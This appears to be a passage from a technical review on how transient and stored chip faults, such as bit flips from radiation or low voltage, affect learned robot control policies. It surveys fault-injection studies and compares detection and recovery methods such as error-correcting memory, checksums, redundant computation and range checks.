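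Faults in the weights also did more damage than temporary faults in the intermediate values, but this may not be because they last longer. Wan and colleagues point out that an image-processing layer uses each weight many times across the picture, so one wrong weight corrupts many results within a single step. The walker's fully connected layers use each weight only once per step.

The test most similar to the stuck command is a mechanical one. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked a joint of a simulated robot arm for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue with the arm working normally. The longer the joint was locked, the less often the policy completed its task.

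An arm on a table doesn't fall over, so some of these failures probably have a different cause from the one in the model. Jo and colleagues suggest that the fault had moved the arm into positions far from those the policy normally encounters. A learned policy may therefore be limited by its training as well as by the motors, and it may reach the training limit first. *FRL-FI* offers some support for this. It found that policies trained by several agents withstood stored faults better than those trained by one, and it attributes the difference to their having learned to react correctly in more situations.

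Short disturbances can still make a learned controller fail if they are large enough. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained four kinds of policy, including one with soft actor-critic, to balance a pole on a simulated cart. They then disturbed the policies' measurements, the force on the cart, or the pole itself, for two steps or for the rest of the run.

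Two-step disturbances to the cart or the pole reduced performance as sharply as lasting ones once they were strong enough, although the researchers had expected the policies to cope better with them. False measurements lasting two steps had no significant effect on any of the policies, even when the error was very large.

The command limit may explain the difference. A false measurement can only cause a wrong command, whose size is limited, while an added force can be larger than any the policy could command. A fault in the walker's chip is more like a false measurement, because each torque must stay between −1 and 1, but the fault can affect all six joints at once.

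Stored faults are often harmless in large networks, and six of the eight bit flips in the model were harmless too. In the simulated part of *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, 300 random flips in the stored weights did no harm. How long a fault lasts matters only if the fault changes the commands enough.

Some policies also carry numbers from one step to the next, such as an average of recent measurements. A one-step fault in such a number keeps affecting the commands until newer measurements replace it. The policies in the beam study carry no such numbers, so their only lasting values are those stored in the chip's memory.

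### How often the network runs

*CREATE*, the low-voltage study by Xie and colleagues, tested two networks that run at very different rates, both part of JARVIS-1, an agent that plays Minecraft. The *planner*, a large language model, splits a task such as making an iron sword into 5 to 20 subtasks. The *controller*, a smaller network trained by reinforcement learning, uses the screen image to pick each action. A subtask takes hundreds of actions, and the agent calls the planner again only if a subtask is unfinished after 600 of them.

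Xie and colleagues injected errors only into the arithmetic and repeated each test at least 100 times. The planner began to fail at a bit error rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the controller at about 10⁻⁴, which is 5,000 times higher.

They attribute the gap mainly to how often each network runs. A wrong action affects one step, and the controller can choose a better one at the next, whereas a wrong plan can misdirect the agent for hundreds of steps. In the worked example, a wrong plan would resemble the constant offset, because the controller would keep working correctly towards the wrong target.

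This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. One call to the planner takes 5.3 trillion multiplications and one to the controller takes 102 billion, so at the same BER the planner makes more errors per call, which could account for a factor of about 50. A single large error can also distort how the planner rescales its intermediate values, a weakness the controller doesn't share. Measuring the effect of frequency alone would require running the same network at different intervals.

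The result also does not show how stored faults would affect the controller. Xie and colleagues drew new errors at every step, so the wrong actions did not keep pushing the agent in one direction, as a wrong weight can. A policy that withstands a BER of 10⁻⁴ in its arithmetic could still fail because of one wrong weight.

The effect of an error also depended on what the agent was doing. While it was looking for trees, errors mostly sent it slightly off course. Chopping required it to strike the same block repeatedly, and an error could ruin the sequence. Success at collecting logs and stone dropped sharply beyond a bit error rate of 10⁻⁴, while success at getting chicken and wool declined gradually. Xie and colleagues suggest that hunting animals already involves a lot of chance, so the agent has more ways to succeed.

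A walking robot probably has similar phases. The same error may matter less while both feet are on the ground than while one foot is about to land. As far as I can tell, nobody has published that comparison for chip faults, but it would be easy to make in a simulator by injecting the same fault at different points of the stride.

### When the measurement is wrong

Feedback reduces the deviation that the policy measures, which may differ from the true one. If the robot in the worked example always reads its lean as 0.1 too high, the command becomes −0.7 × (*x* + 0.1). The robot then settles at a lean of −0.14 because the policy, though working as intended, is correcting a lean that doesn't exist.

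*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that changes the set-up of simulated robot arms, for example by moving a camera or raising the table. It does not inject computing faults, but one set of tests corrupts the reported position and angle of the robot's hand.

These arms have two feedback loops. A vision-language-action model uses camera images to output a command for a small movement, and a conventional controller moves the joints to carry it out. Cui and colleagues first gave false hand positions only to the model, then put the same errors into the conventional controller's estimate of hand position. The table shows the results for one model, OpenVLA-OFT, on one group of tasks.

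| Typical position error | Success with false reports to the model | Success with errors in the controller's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 98.2% | 99% |
| 5 mm | 97.0% | 98% |
| 10 mm | 97.2% | 89% |
| 20 mm | 96.0% | 47% |

The second column of results comes from 100 runs per row, so the 47% has a margin of error of about 10 points, far smaller than the drop. The model could ignore the false reports because the cameras showed it where the arm was. The conventional controller had no camera, so it moved the arm to correct errors that weren't there.

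The results differed for other models. X-VLA uses the reported position to calculate its movements, and its success rate fell by about 20 percentage points at the largest error, 5 centimetres. NORA and MolmoAct showed no change, but only because neither takes the reported position as an input. A tester who finds an input fault harmless should therefore check whether the policy uses that input.

The walker's policy has no camera and gets all its information about the body from 17 numbers. A lasting error in one of them would therefore resemble an error in the arm controller's estimate. A one-step error in the same number would cause wrong torques for at most one step.

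*LIBERO-RIG* also tested how much a policy depends on fresh images. OpenVLA-OFT computes eight actions at a time, which take 0.4 seconds at the normal rate of 20 steps per second. When Cui and colleagues slowed the arm's control loop to 5 steps per second, those eight actions took 1.6 seconds, and success fell to about 10% of its normal level. Giving the robot four times as long to finish raised this only to 21%. Giving the model a new image every 0.4 seconds raised it to 80%.

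The control step may therefore be the wrong unit for analysing hardware faults. An error in one OpenVLA-OFT calculation can corrupt eight consecutive movements before the model processes a new observation. In the worked example, four wrong commands in a row were enough to make the robot fall, so testers should count how many commands depend on each run of the network.

### Can learned controllers reject disturbances?

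Bodmann and colleagues call it a "false myth" that feedback makes controllers learned by soft actor-critic reliable. In their data, most Humanoid and Walker2D runs with a visible chip error stopped early. Some still ended correctly, so even these policies rejected some disturbances, and the paper's conclusion that such controllers can't reject disturbances is broader than its data support.

Work on other robots contradicts the general claim. On a real robot, the soft actor-critic policy for Minitaur handled obstacles that were absent from its training. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, used a faster version of the same method to train simulated humanoids to walk on rough ground while the simulator pushed them every 1 to 3 seconds. They also trained policies, again with pushes, to imitate human movements, and these policies completed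 a dance of more than two minutes on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FastDSAC*, ran policies trained with a related method on a G1, which stayed stable under moderate pushes.

The training conditions may explain part of the difference. Gymnasium's standard walking tasks contain no pushes, so the policies in the beam study had little training in recovering from one. That would be a weakness of those policies, not of soft actor-critic or feedback in general.

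However, these robots all had healthy chips. In the worked example, the healthy policy halves any small lean, whatever caused it. With its gain cut to 0.1, the same policy can't correct even a small push. Experiments with pushes therefore can't show that a policy would still work with a fault in its own weights.

Stored faults could explain many of the falls in the beam study, because the chip kept the policy's weights in memory between steps and its buffers had no error correction. The rough estimate for a one-metre body also supports this explanation, since a single wrong step should use up only a small part of the margin. In addition, an unusually large share of Humanoid's errors began in the first half of a run, which would make sense if some faults carried over from one run to the next.

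The error rates suggest the opposite. They were similar with and without the simulator, even though flips in the stored weights should have built up while the chip waited for the simulator. Both arguments are weak because there were few errors.

The simple estimate might also understate the danger of one-step faults. One fault can corrupt several torques at once, and may do so just as a foot lands. Young and Pugeault's simulated walker lost much of its reward after some tiny changes to its starting position, so a policy can be fragile even without a hardware fault. Bodmann and colleagues did not separate one-step faults from stored ones, and either kind could explain their published results.

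### An experiment that would decide

The most direct test would repeat the beam study with two groups of runs. In one group, the chip would keep its weights between steps, as before. In the other, the host would reload them before every step. The simulator waits for the chip, so reloading would not delay the robot's movements.

If wrong weights cause most of the falls, the share of faulty runs that end in a fall should drop sharply in the second group. If the share stays about the same, the weights are not the main cause. The falls could then come from one-step faults or from a lasting fault elsewhere in the chip, such as in a control register. Fully resetting the chip before every step in a third group would distinguish these two causes.

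About 25 faulty runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the fall rate from 80% to 40%. Collecting those runs would take a little over an hour of beam time per group at the beam study's highest error rate, with the chip computing a fifth of the time. A body with a lower error rate would need more beam time.

Much of the question can be tested in a simulator, without a beam. A tester could take wrong torques recorded from a faulty chip, apply them for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or more steps, and then let the policy run correctly. The tests should use the same starting positions and moments of the stride for every duration. If most robots recover from one wrong step but fall after 16, feedback does correct brief faults, and the dispute is about how long the faults in the beam study lasted. If most fall after one step, Bodmann and colleagues are right about these policies.

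Testing the claim about soft actor-critic in particular would require running other controllers on the same body, including a soft actor-critic policy trained with pushes and a conventional controller. If all of them fall after the same one-step fault, the likely cause is the body's narrow margin. If only the original policies fall, the cause is how they were trained.

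## Why spare capacity in the network does not stop every fault

Feedback can correct a wrong command only after the robot has received it. Before that, redundancy among the network's tens of thousands of weights can dilute the error, but it protects against some errors far better than others. Bodmann and colleagues found that their simulated robots usually failed "despite the feedback and intrinsic redundancy" of learned policies.

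### Learned and engineered redundancy

Engineers create redundancy by computing the same value several times and comparing the results. If three copies give 0.4, 0.4 and 60, a majority vote returns 0.4.

A trained network has spare capacity because many weights are close to zero, several units often respond to similar features, and more than one action may be acceptable. This helps when a fault removes a contribution, but a fault can also add a false one. The network has no duplicate copies to outvote the false value and does not check whether values are plausible, so it sums the false contribution with the rest. For example, if three units with similar roles output 0.4, 0.4 and 60 and the next layer averages them, the result is about 20.

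Deleting a weight of exactly 0 changes nothing, but flipping its top bit can give it the largest magnitude in its layer. If one integer step stands for 0.01, the flip changes the weight from 0 to −1.28, the most extreme value the format allows.

Some stages of a task also allow a wider range of acceptable actions than others, which helps explain why errors harmed the Minecraft agent more while it was chopping than while it was looking for trees. Xie and colleagues found that its controller gave the available actions nearly equal scores during the search but scored one action far above the others during the chopping.

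It is possible to design a policy in which no single stored number matters much. Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient*, represent each action by a vector of thousands of numbers. The policy encodes the current state as a vector of the same length and picks the action that matches it best. If each stored number is a single bit, the chance that random flips change the choice is at most

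2*A* × exp(−*D*(1 − 2*p*)²*Δ*² / 8),

where *A* is the number of actions, *D* the length of the vectors, *p* the chance that a bit flips and *Δ* the lead of the best match over the next. With four actions, a lead of 0.1 and 10% of the bits flipped, the limit is about 0.3% for vectors of 10,000 numbers. For vectors of 1,000 numbers the formula gives a value above 1, which guarantees nothing.

In simulated building control, Masukawa and colleagues' policies lost performance more gradually under random bit flips than ordinary neural policies did. However, the comparison favours their design, because the flips could hit any weight in the neural policies but only the action vectors in theirs, not the fixed random numbers that encode the state.

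### How an error fades or spreads

The walker's hidden layers use *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a fault changes a unit's sum from 0.3 to −50, ReLU outputs 0 and the error shrinks to 0.3. If the fault changes the sum to +50, ReLU outputs 50 and the error stays at 49.7.

Image networks often use *max-pooling*, which keeps only the largest of a few neighbouring values. It discards a wrong value if a neighbour is larger, but if the wrong value is the largest, it discards the correct ones instead. Max-pooling therefore mainly removes errors that make a value too low. An 8-bit chip also rounds the output of each layer, which usually removes very small errors in either direction.

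How far an error spreads depends on the type of layer. A convolutional layer, the usual type for images, reuses each weight across the whole picture, about 10,000 times for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels. A fully connected layer passes every value to every unit in the next layer. In the walker's default network, an error in one weight can spread as follows.

| Layer with the wrong weight | Share of all weights | What the error can reach |
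|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | One unit, then all 256 units of the next layer and all six torques |
| Second | 92% | One unit, then all six torques |
| Last | 2% | One torque, with no further layer in between |

If a tester flips bits in 100 weights chosen at random, only about two will be in the last layer, which sets the torques. Testing each layer separately gives a much more accurate measure of how faults in that layer affect the controller.

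### Damage by location and layer

Temporary faults in the drone's network did the least damage when they hit the camera input, more when they hit the intermediate values and the most when they hit the weights. Wan and colleagues injected the intermediate faults after ReLU, so ReLU could not mask them, and each wrong value went to every unit in the next layer.

Wan and colleagues also injected faults into one layer at a time. The first two convolutional layers, which end in ReLU and max-pooling, were the least affected. The third convolutional layer, which has no pooling, and the layers after it were generally more vulnerable. Faults did the most damage in the second fully connected layer, which is the network's last layer and directly determines the drone's action.

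We would expect this order from masking and spreading, but the test does not separate their effects from those of other differences between the layers. For example, a larger layer receives more flips at the same bit error rate. Repeating the comparison with one flip per layer would remove that difference.

Work on language models offers some evidence that the last layer is a weak point. *Not All Errors Are Equal*, a fault-injection study from 2026, reports that steps that reduce the number of values amplify the effect of errors. The walker's last layer is such a step, since it reduces 256 values to six.

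### Bits stuck at 1 and at 0

In the grid-world network, bits stuck at 1 did more damage than bits stuck at 0, partly because 0 bits outnumbered 1 bits by 7.17 to 1. Wan and colleagues add that the errors also tended to be larger, because setting a high bit to 1 turns a small weight into a large one. In the lookup-table policy, 0 bits outnumbered 1 bits by 3.18 to 1, and the two types of fault had similar effects.

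The ratio depends on how the policy stores its numbers, so it may not apply to other robots. In the usual 8-bit format for signed integers, 3 is 00000011 and −3 is 11111101. Together they contain seven 0s and nine 1s. If a policy has few weights of exactly zero and as many small negative weights as small positive ones, 0s and 1s will be about equally common.

Stuck-at-0 faults are as dangerous as stuck-at-1 faults when a policy's stored numbers contain a fairly even mix of 0s and 1s, as they do with signed 8-bit integers. A top bit stuck at 0 turns −3 into 125, and a top bit stuck at 1 turns 3 into −125. The Edge TPU uses unsigned integers, in which a number near the middle of the range, such as 128, often stands for zero, and this also gives a fairly even mix. Testers should count the 0s and 1s in their own policy before assuming that one type of fault is worse.

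### How normalization spreads one error

Many large networks, including the language models that some robots use for planning, contain *normalization* steps that keep the values within a convenient range. A common version replaces each value *x* with

(*x* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the mean of all the values in the vector and *σ* is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Since *μ* and *σ* depend on every value, one wrong value changes all the results. In the table, a fault changes the fourth of eight values from 0 to 64.

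| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Correct values after normalization | 1.63 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.82 | −1.63 |
| Values with the fault | 2 | 1 | 1 | 64 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Faulty values after normalization | −0.28 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 2.64 | −0.38 | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.47 |

The fault raises the mean from 0 to 8 and the standard deviation from 1.2 to 21.2. Only one of the eight values is wrong before normalization, but all eight are wrong afterwards, and the seven that were correct are now so close together that their differences hardly affect the next layer.

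Xie and colleagues found this weakness in the planner of their Minecraft agent. The parts of the planner that feed into a normalization step failed at lower error rates than its other parts, while the controller's parts differed little in the error rates at which they failed. In their examples, an error raised the planner's mean from 5.36 to 9.93 but the controller's standard deviation only from 7.05 to 7.21. These figures illustrate the effect but don't measure the difference between the two networks, because one pair is means and the other is standard deviations.

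They attribute the difference to outliers, a few values in large language models that are far larger than the rest. This explanation seems incomplete, because an existing outlier makes the spread less sensitive to an error of a given size. If one of the eight values in the table had already been 64 without any fault, a second 64 would raise the standard deviation only from 21 to 28. Outliers may instead do harm through the number format. The 8-bit scale has to cover them, which makes each step, and therefore the error from each flipped bit, larger relative to the ordinary values.

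An experiment by Xie and colleagues supports the link with outliers, whatever the exact reason for it. They transformed the planner's weights to spread the outliers across many values, without changing the network's fault-free output. At a bit error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, this improved success by at least 40% on both tasks they tried.

*ReaLM* (2025), an earlier study, found the same weakness in two language models with different types of normalization. The parts before a normalization step tolerated many small errors but did not tolerate a few large ones. In other parts, even a large error affected only a limited set of values.

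### What this means for a small walking policy

The walker's default network has no normalization layers, so it avoids this problem. But it also has no pooling and only two hidden layers to absorb an error, and its output can take any value between −1 and 1.

Suppose a flip of the top bit changes a last-layer weight by 1.28, and the unit that feeds it outputs 0.5. The sum that sets one joint's torque is then off by 0.64. The policy passes this sum through *tanh*, which keeps the torque between −1 and 1, so a torque that should be 0 becomes about 0.56 in one direction or the other. The error is more than half the joint's maximum torque, and it returns whenever that unit is active. If the lowest bit flips instead, the torque is off by only 0.005.

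Other small policies also use tanh in their hidden layers. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) describes one with 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 tanh units and four outputs. Tanh limits the error in a unit's output to 2, however wrong the unit's sum is, whereas ReLU can pass on a positive error as large as the number format allows. But a tanh unit is rarely at exactly 0, so it seldom cancels the effect of a wrong weight in the next layer. A layer of 64 units also has less spare capacity than one of 256. Which design copes better with faults is an open question that could be tested in simulation with little effort.

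Input faults are likely to affect the walker more than the drone, because few of the walker's 17 measurements can substitute for one another.

### Fault-injection results from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have injected computing faults into a small walking policy. Recent papers on "fault-tolerant" walking, such as *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) and *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026), are about motor failures.

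There is more evidence on vision-language-action models, which are many thousands of times larger than the walker's policy. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, a simulated arm completed 88% of its runs when the model had no faults and 80% with 300 random bit flips in the model's 8-bit weights. With three flips chosen to do the most damage, it completed none of 50 runs. The spare capacity was therefore very uneven, and the number of wrong bits was a poor guide to the harm.

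Most of the harmful bits were in a small part of the network. When the researchers allowed no flips in one early layer, which held 3.1% of the weights, the arm succeeded in 24 of 30 runs after the three most damaging flips they could find elsewhere. When they protected a random 3% of the weights instead, it succeeded in only three of 30.

The number of flips needed to cause failure also depended on the output stage. Models that computed their movements directly failed after one to five chosen flips, while models that started from random numbers and refined them over several rounds needed roughly 100 to 300. These counts are upper limits, because a better search might find a smaller set that causes failure. The walker's policy computes its torques directly, like the more fragile models, but its size is so different that the comparison is weak.

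How well the models tolerated random bit flips depended on the number format. With weights in 16-bit floating point, ten or more random flips produced invalid numbers in one of the models. *FATCAT*, which tested a real robot arm, also found that the effect of a fault depended on which part of the model it hit.

A random fault is very unlikely to hit three particular bits among the roughly 50 billion in such a model, so the results for random flips are the better guide to the effects of radiation. But they can't rule out that a few bits are very dangerous, and no tester could try every bit.

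A tester could try every possible single-bit flip in the walker's stored weights. The 71,424 weights contain 571,392 bits, and each bit can be flipped in its own simulated run. If a run takes one second, the whole set takes about 159 hours on one processor core, or two and a half hours on 64. The tester would then have a complete list of the single flips that make the walker fall from one starting position. Covering 20 starting positions would take about two days on 64 cores.

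## Catching faults while the robot runs

A robot in service needs to detect and handle faults before it falls. No single method works for every fault, so the choice of method depends on which faults matter most.

| Protection | One-step fault in the arithmetic | Flipped weight | Defective arithmetic unit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | No | Yes, if only one bit per word is wrong | No | One-eighth more memory |
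| Checksum on the weights, then a reload | No | Yes | No | Time to read and rewrite the weights |
| Running the policy twice on one chip | Yes | No | Sometimes | Twice the computation |
| Checksum on each layer's results | Yes | Yes, once the weight affects a result | Usually | One extra output per layer |
| Three chips with a vote | Yes | Yes | Yes, if only one chip is defective | Three times the hardware |
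| Range check | Large errors only | Large errors only | Large errors only | One comparison per value |

### Protecting the stored weights

Error-correcting memory usually adds eight check bits to each 64-bit word. Each check bit records whether a particular set of data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. If one bit flips, the combination of failed checks identifies it, and the memory flips it back. If two bits are wrong, the memory can report the error but can't repair the word. If three or more are wrong, it may flip the wrong bit while trying to repair the word.

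This works well against particle strikes but badly for memory run at very low voltage, where many words have several wrong bits. The code also protects only the memory that has it. Daniels (2026), an aviation software engineer, points out in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that the code does not help when a bit flips inside the processor, for example in a register.

Software can protect the weights with a *checksum*, a short number calculated from all of them. The host calculates it when it loads the policy, recalculates it at intervals and reloads the weights if it has changed. A standard 32-bit checksum changes whenever a single bit flips, and the walker's weights take up only about 71 kilobytes.

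If the checksum is wrong again right after a reload, a memory cell is probably defective or weak, and further reloads won't help. The host then has to move the weights to other cells, raise the voltage or take the robot out of service. If the host can't read the weights back from the accelerator, it can reload them on a schedule.

Another option is to keep several copies of the weights. The landing gear software of the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on, held three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. When one copy was inconsistent with the others, the software restored it from them and logged the event. The inverted copy helps if a fault forces the same bit to 1 in all three, because the copies then no longer match. Three copies of the walker's weights would take about 214 kilobytes.

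### Checking the arithmetic

A chip can multiply wrongly even when the weights are correct. The simplest test is to run the policy twice on the same measurements and compare the torques. With integer arithmetic, a healthy chip gives the same result each time, so any difference means there is a fault. A third run can then show which result is right.

If a stored weight is wrong, however, both runs use it and produce the same wrong torque. A defective multiplier may also make the same error in both runs. A designer could reduce both problems by storing a second copy of the weights, with the hidden units in a different order, for the second run. The reordering doesn't change the correct output, but the second run reads different memory cells and sends most products through different multipliers.

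A controller can have enough time to double its computation. The Minecraft controller that Xie and colleagues studied takes 0.94 milliseconds per run on their simulated accelerator and needs to produce a new action only every 33 milliseconds. However, in their comparison, doubling the computation gave high reliability but at least doubled the energy use. That defeats the purpose of lowering the voltage, which is to save energy, but the extra energy use may well be acceptable for a robot running at normal voltage.

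A much cheaper check uses a property of matrix multiplication. If a layer computes outputs *y*ᵢ from inputs *x*ⱼ and weights *W*ᵢⱼ, then

sum of all *y*ᵢ = sum over *j* of (*c*ⱼ × *x*ⱼ), where *c*ⱼ is the sum of all weights that multiply *x*ⱼ.

A fault-free machine calculates the numbers *c*ⱼ once, before the robot starts work. For example, if a layer has two outputs with weights (2, 3) and (1, −1), then *c* is (3, 2). For the inputs 4 and 5, the outputs are 23 and −1, which add up to 22, and the check also gives 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22. If a bit flip changes the weight 3 to 67, the outputs add up to 342, but the check still gives 22.

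For a layer of 256 units, the check adds one output, or 0.4% more multiplications. Unlike a second run, it detects a wrong weight if the input to that weight isn't zero. It can't detect a wrong input, because both sides of the equation use it. Two errors can also occasionally cancel out. The check uses the sums from before the chip applies ReLU and rounds them, and not every accelerator makes these sums available. Xie and colleagues found that a method of this kind became impractical below 0.85 volts, because so many errors set off a recovery.

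Three computers that vote on their output can tolerate almost any fault in one of them, including a crash, without interrupting the robot, but they also add the most overhead. In *MAVFI*, a study of simulated drones with conventional flight software, Hsiao, Wan and colleagues used a performance model to estimate flight times with triple hardware and with the study's software checks. A DJI Spark, a small commercial drone, took 1.91 times as long to complete a flight with triple hardware, because the extra weight and heat slowed it down. The other drone they modelled took only 1.06 times as long.

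Those estimates are for complete flight computers, and the walker's policy is tiny by comparison. A host that does a billion multiplications per second could recompute the policy's output from its own copy of the weights in about 0.07 milliseconds. This would check the accelerator against a separate chip at every step, though a robot with such a host might not need the accelerator. Comparing copies does not catch a false measurement that every copy receives.

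### Range checks

A *range check* records the normal range of values in a fault-free policy and rejects any value outside it. The check takes little compute because it compares each value with a fixed limit instead of recomputing it.

Wan and colleagues used this method in their grid-world and drone tests. After training, they recorded the lowest and highest values in each layer and widened both limits by 10%. If a value fell outside these limits, the policy skipped the operations that used it. They compared only the sign and whole-number bits, since errors in the fraction bits did little harm.

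With random bit flips in the weights, the check doubled the success rate in the grid world and improved the drone's flight by 39%, while adding less than 3% to the running time. Both gains are relative to an unprotected faulty policy, so they don't show how close the protected policy came to normal performance.

The number format largely determines how much such a check can catch. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −0.6 and 0.8, so the check's limits are −0.66 and 0.88, and the weights are stored as 8-bit integers in steps of 0.01. If the top bit of a weight of 0.5 flips, the weight becomes −0.78, and if the next bit flips, it becomes 1.14. The check catches both of these flips but misses the other six, which leave the weight between 0.18 and 0.58.

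If the designer instead fits the 8-bit format closely to the layer, as fault tolerance requires, the largest number the format can hold is 0.8. No bit flip can then push a weight above the upper limit, and few can push one below the lower limit. A range check on the weights is therefore of little use in a well-quantized policy. It is more useful on the sums, which the chip holds in wider registers.

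### Limits from running statistics

Fixed limits suit a policy that no longer changes. Amarnath and Chatterjee, in *A Novel Approach to Error Resilience in Online Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from 2023, wanted limits that could follow a policy while it is still learning. Their program keeps a running mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* for the output of every unit outside the last layer. When the *N*th output *y* arrives, it calculates

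new *μ* = old *μ* + (*y* − old *μ*) / *N*

new *M* = old *M* + (*y* − old *μ*) × (*y* − new *μ*)

*σ* = √(*M* / *N*),

where *M* is the running sum of squared deviations. The program never has to store past outputs.

It then needs to decide how far from the mean is too far. Chebyshev's inequality gives an answer that holds for any distribution with a finite standard deviation:

P(|*y* − *μ*| ≥ *kσ*) ≤ 1/*k*².

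For their first test, Amarnath and Chatterjee chose *k* = 31.62, which guarantees that at most 0.1% of healthy outputs break the limit. ReLU units never go below zero and so need only an upper limit. For those they used Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version:

P(*y* − *μ* ≥ *t*) ≤ *σ*² / (*σ*² + *t*²).

They set the right-hand side to 0.025%, which puts the limit about 63.2 standard deviations above the mean. At such a low rate, Chebyshev's inequality would have given almost the same limit.

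The program sets any output beyond its limit to zero. For tanh units, it checks the sum before applying tanh, because tanh turns a wildly wrong sum into an ordinary-looking 1 or −1.

Zeroing isn't suitable for the output layer, because a zero there is itself a command. Amarnath and Chatterjee instead protect that layer with triple redundancy, which adds little computation because the layer is small. For the walker's default network, computing the last layer three times would add only about 4% to the multiplications.

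The first test task was balancing a pendulum, using a network with hidden layers of 16 and 32 tanh units and 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each step upright earned one point, up to 1,000. Single-bit errors did little harm, even without protection, until they became very frequent. When each error flipped four or eight bits, the unprotected policy's average score over 600 runs fell steadily as errors became more common, while the protected policy's barely changed. An alternative method, which filters out extreme values by taking medians, also slowed the decline but lowered the score even without faults.

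The other task was the video game Pong, played by a larger network with ReLU units and 16-bit floating-point numbers. Each game ends with a score between −21 and 21. In tests of 50 games per setting, the limits restored nearly normal scores for errors of one, four and eight bits.

These are good results, but both networks used floating point, in which a flipped exponent bit can produce an enormous number. The limits are wide enough to miss almost anything smaller. A unit with a mean output of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 could output nearly 26 before the Pong limit took effect. An 8-bit format fitted to that unit could not represent a value that large, so the check would never act. The tests also didn't inject errors into the output layer, so they don't cover the faults that affect a command most directly.

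The overhead was higher than for fixed limits. On an ordinary processor, the pendulum policy needed 38% more reads from cache memory and 37% more unconditional jumps between instructions. Amarnath and Chatterjee used standard software components, and a version written for the purpose would probably have less overhead.

### Zeroing errors in the circuit

Xie and colleagues built the range check into the chip's design. A row of small circuits at the bottom of the grid of multipliers receives the results of each matrix multiplication. Each circuit compares a result with the largest value that the 8-bit output can represent and replaces anything larger with zero, whereas an ordinary chip would replace it with that largest value.

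The added circuits increase the chip's area by 0.08% and its power use by 0.10%. In the Minecraft tests, they raised the planner's success rate from 0% to between 83% and 85% at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵. The controller's success rate rose by up to 73 percentage points at a bit error rate of 5 × 10⁻³. The method works particularly well for errors caused by low voltage because those tend to affect the high-order bits.

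Replacing a large value with zero carries a small risk. If a healthy sum goes slightly beyond the limit, say to 130 when the limit is 127, an ordinary chip makes an error of 3, while this one makes an error of 130. The limits therefore have to be set from a wide range of situations, including the stumbles and pushes in which a walker's network produces its most extreme values.

Zeroing a faulty value also limits the error without repairing it. In the tipping-robot example, flipping the top bit of the only weight made the policy push the wrong way, and the robot passed the point of no return at step 6. If a check had set that weight to zero, the robot would have had no correction and would have passed that point at step 15. Other units in a large network can often make up for the missing value, but in a small network zeroing may only delay failure long enough to reload the weights.

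### Wrong values inside the normal range

All of these range checks miss a wrong value that looks normal. In the same example, flipping the second-highest bit cut the policy's gain from 0.7 to 0.06. No range check would flag a weight for being that small, but the change was enough to make the robot fall.

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that smaller errors remain and still do damage. At 0.75 volts, where the unprotected agent almost always failed, the range check alone restored an average of 71% of the normal success rate across eight tasks. They reached 97% only after also changing the planner's weights to spread out its unusually large values.

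A tighter range catches more faults. Hsiao and colleagues checked how much each variable had changed since the previous reading instead of checking the variable itself. A drone's position can take almost any value, but it can't change much between readings. For the three variables they illustrate, the range of normal changes was 76% to 98% narrower than the range of normal values. Torques are harder to check this way, since a walking robot's torques can change abruptly when a foot lands. Separate limits for each part of the stride may help.

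A program can also check whether several values fit together. Hsiao and colleagues trained an *autoencoder*, a small network that compresses 13 of the drone's variables into three numbers and then tries to reconstruct all 13. It learned from healthy flights, so it reconstructs normal combinations well. The program raises an alarm if the reconstruction is worse than in any healthy flight, even when each variable is within its own range.

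In the hardest of four simulated environments, the drone succeeded in 85% of flights without faults and 75.3% with a single bit flip per flight. Checking each variable separately raised the success rate with bit flips to 83.0%, and using the autoencoder instead raised it to 84.7%. With 300 flights per method, the difference between the two checks is about five flights and could easily be due to chance. But the autoencoder did slightly better in all four environments, which makes a real advantage plausible. These results don't show how well the autoencoder would work with a learned walking policy.

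A robot needs to compare a result with a second calculation or a checksum to reliably catch an error that produces a normal-looking value. A range check is worth including where it adds almost no overhead, but it is a poor substitute for either.

### What to do when an alarm goes off

The robot's first response to an alarm should be mild, because nearly all alarms may be false. At 125 control steps per second, a check that gives a false alarm once in a million steps would give one every 2.2 hours of walking. At the highest error rate in the beam study, a single chip would have a silent error about once in 2,200 years of normal use. A robot that lay down at every alarm would therefore spend far more time on the floor than one with no protection.

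Repeating the calculation is a sensible first response because it removes most one-step faults. If the results still look wrong, the host can reload the weights. The robot needs a different source of commands only if reloading doesn't fix the problem.

A crash leaves fewer options because no new command arrives. A watchdog can detect this after one or two missed steps, and the software may be able to recover by itself. Hsiao and colleagues note that in the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for robot software, the main program can restart a crashed part automatically. The motors still need a fallback behavior until the software recovers.

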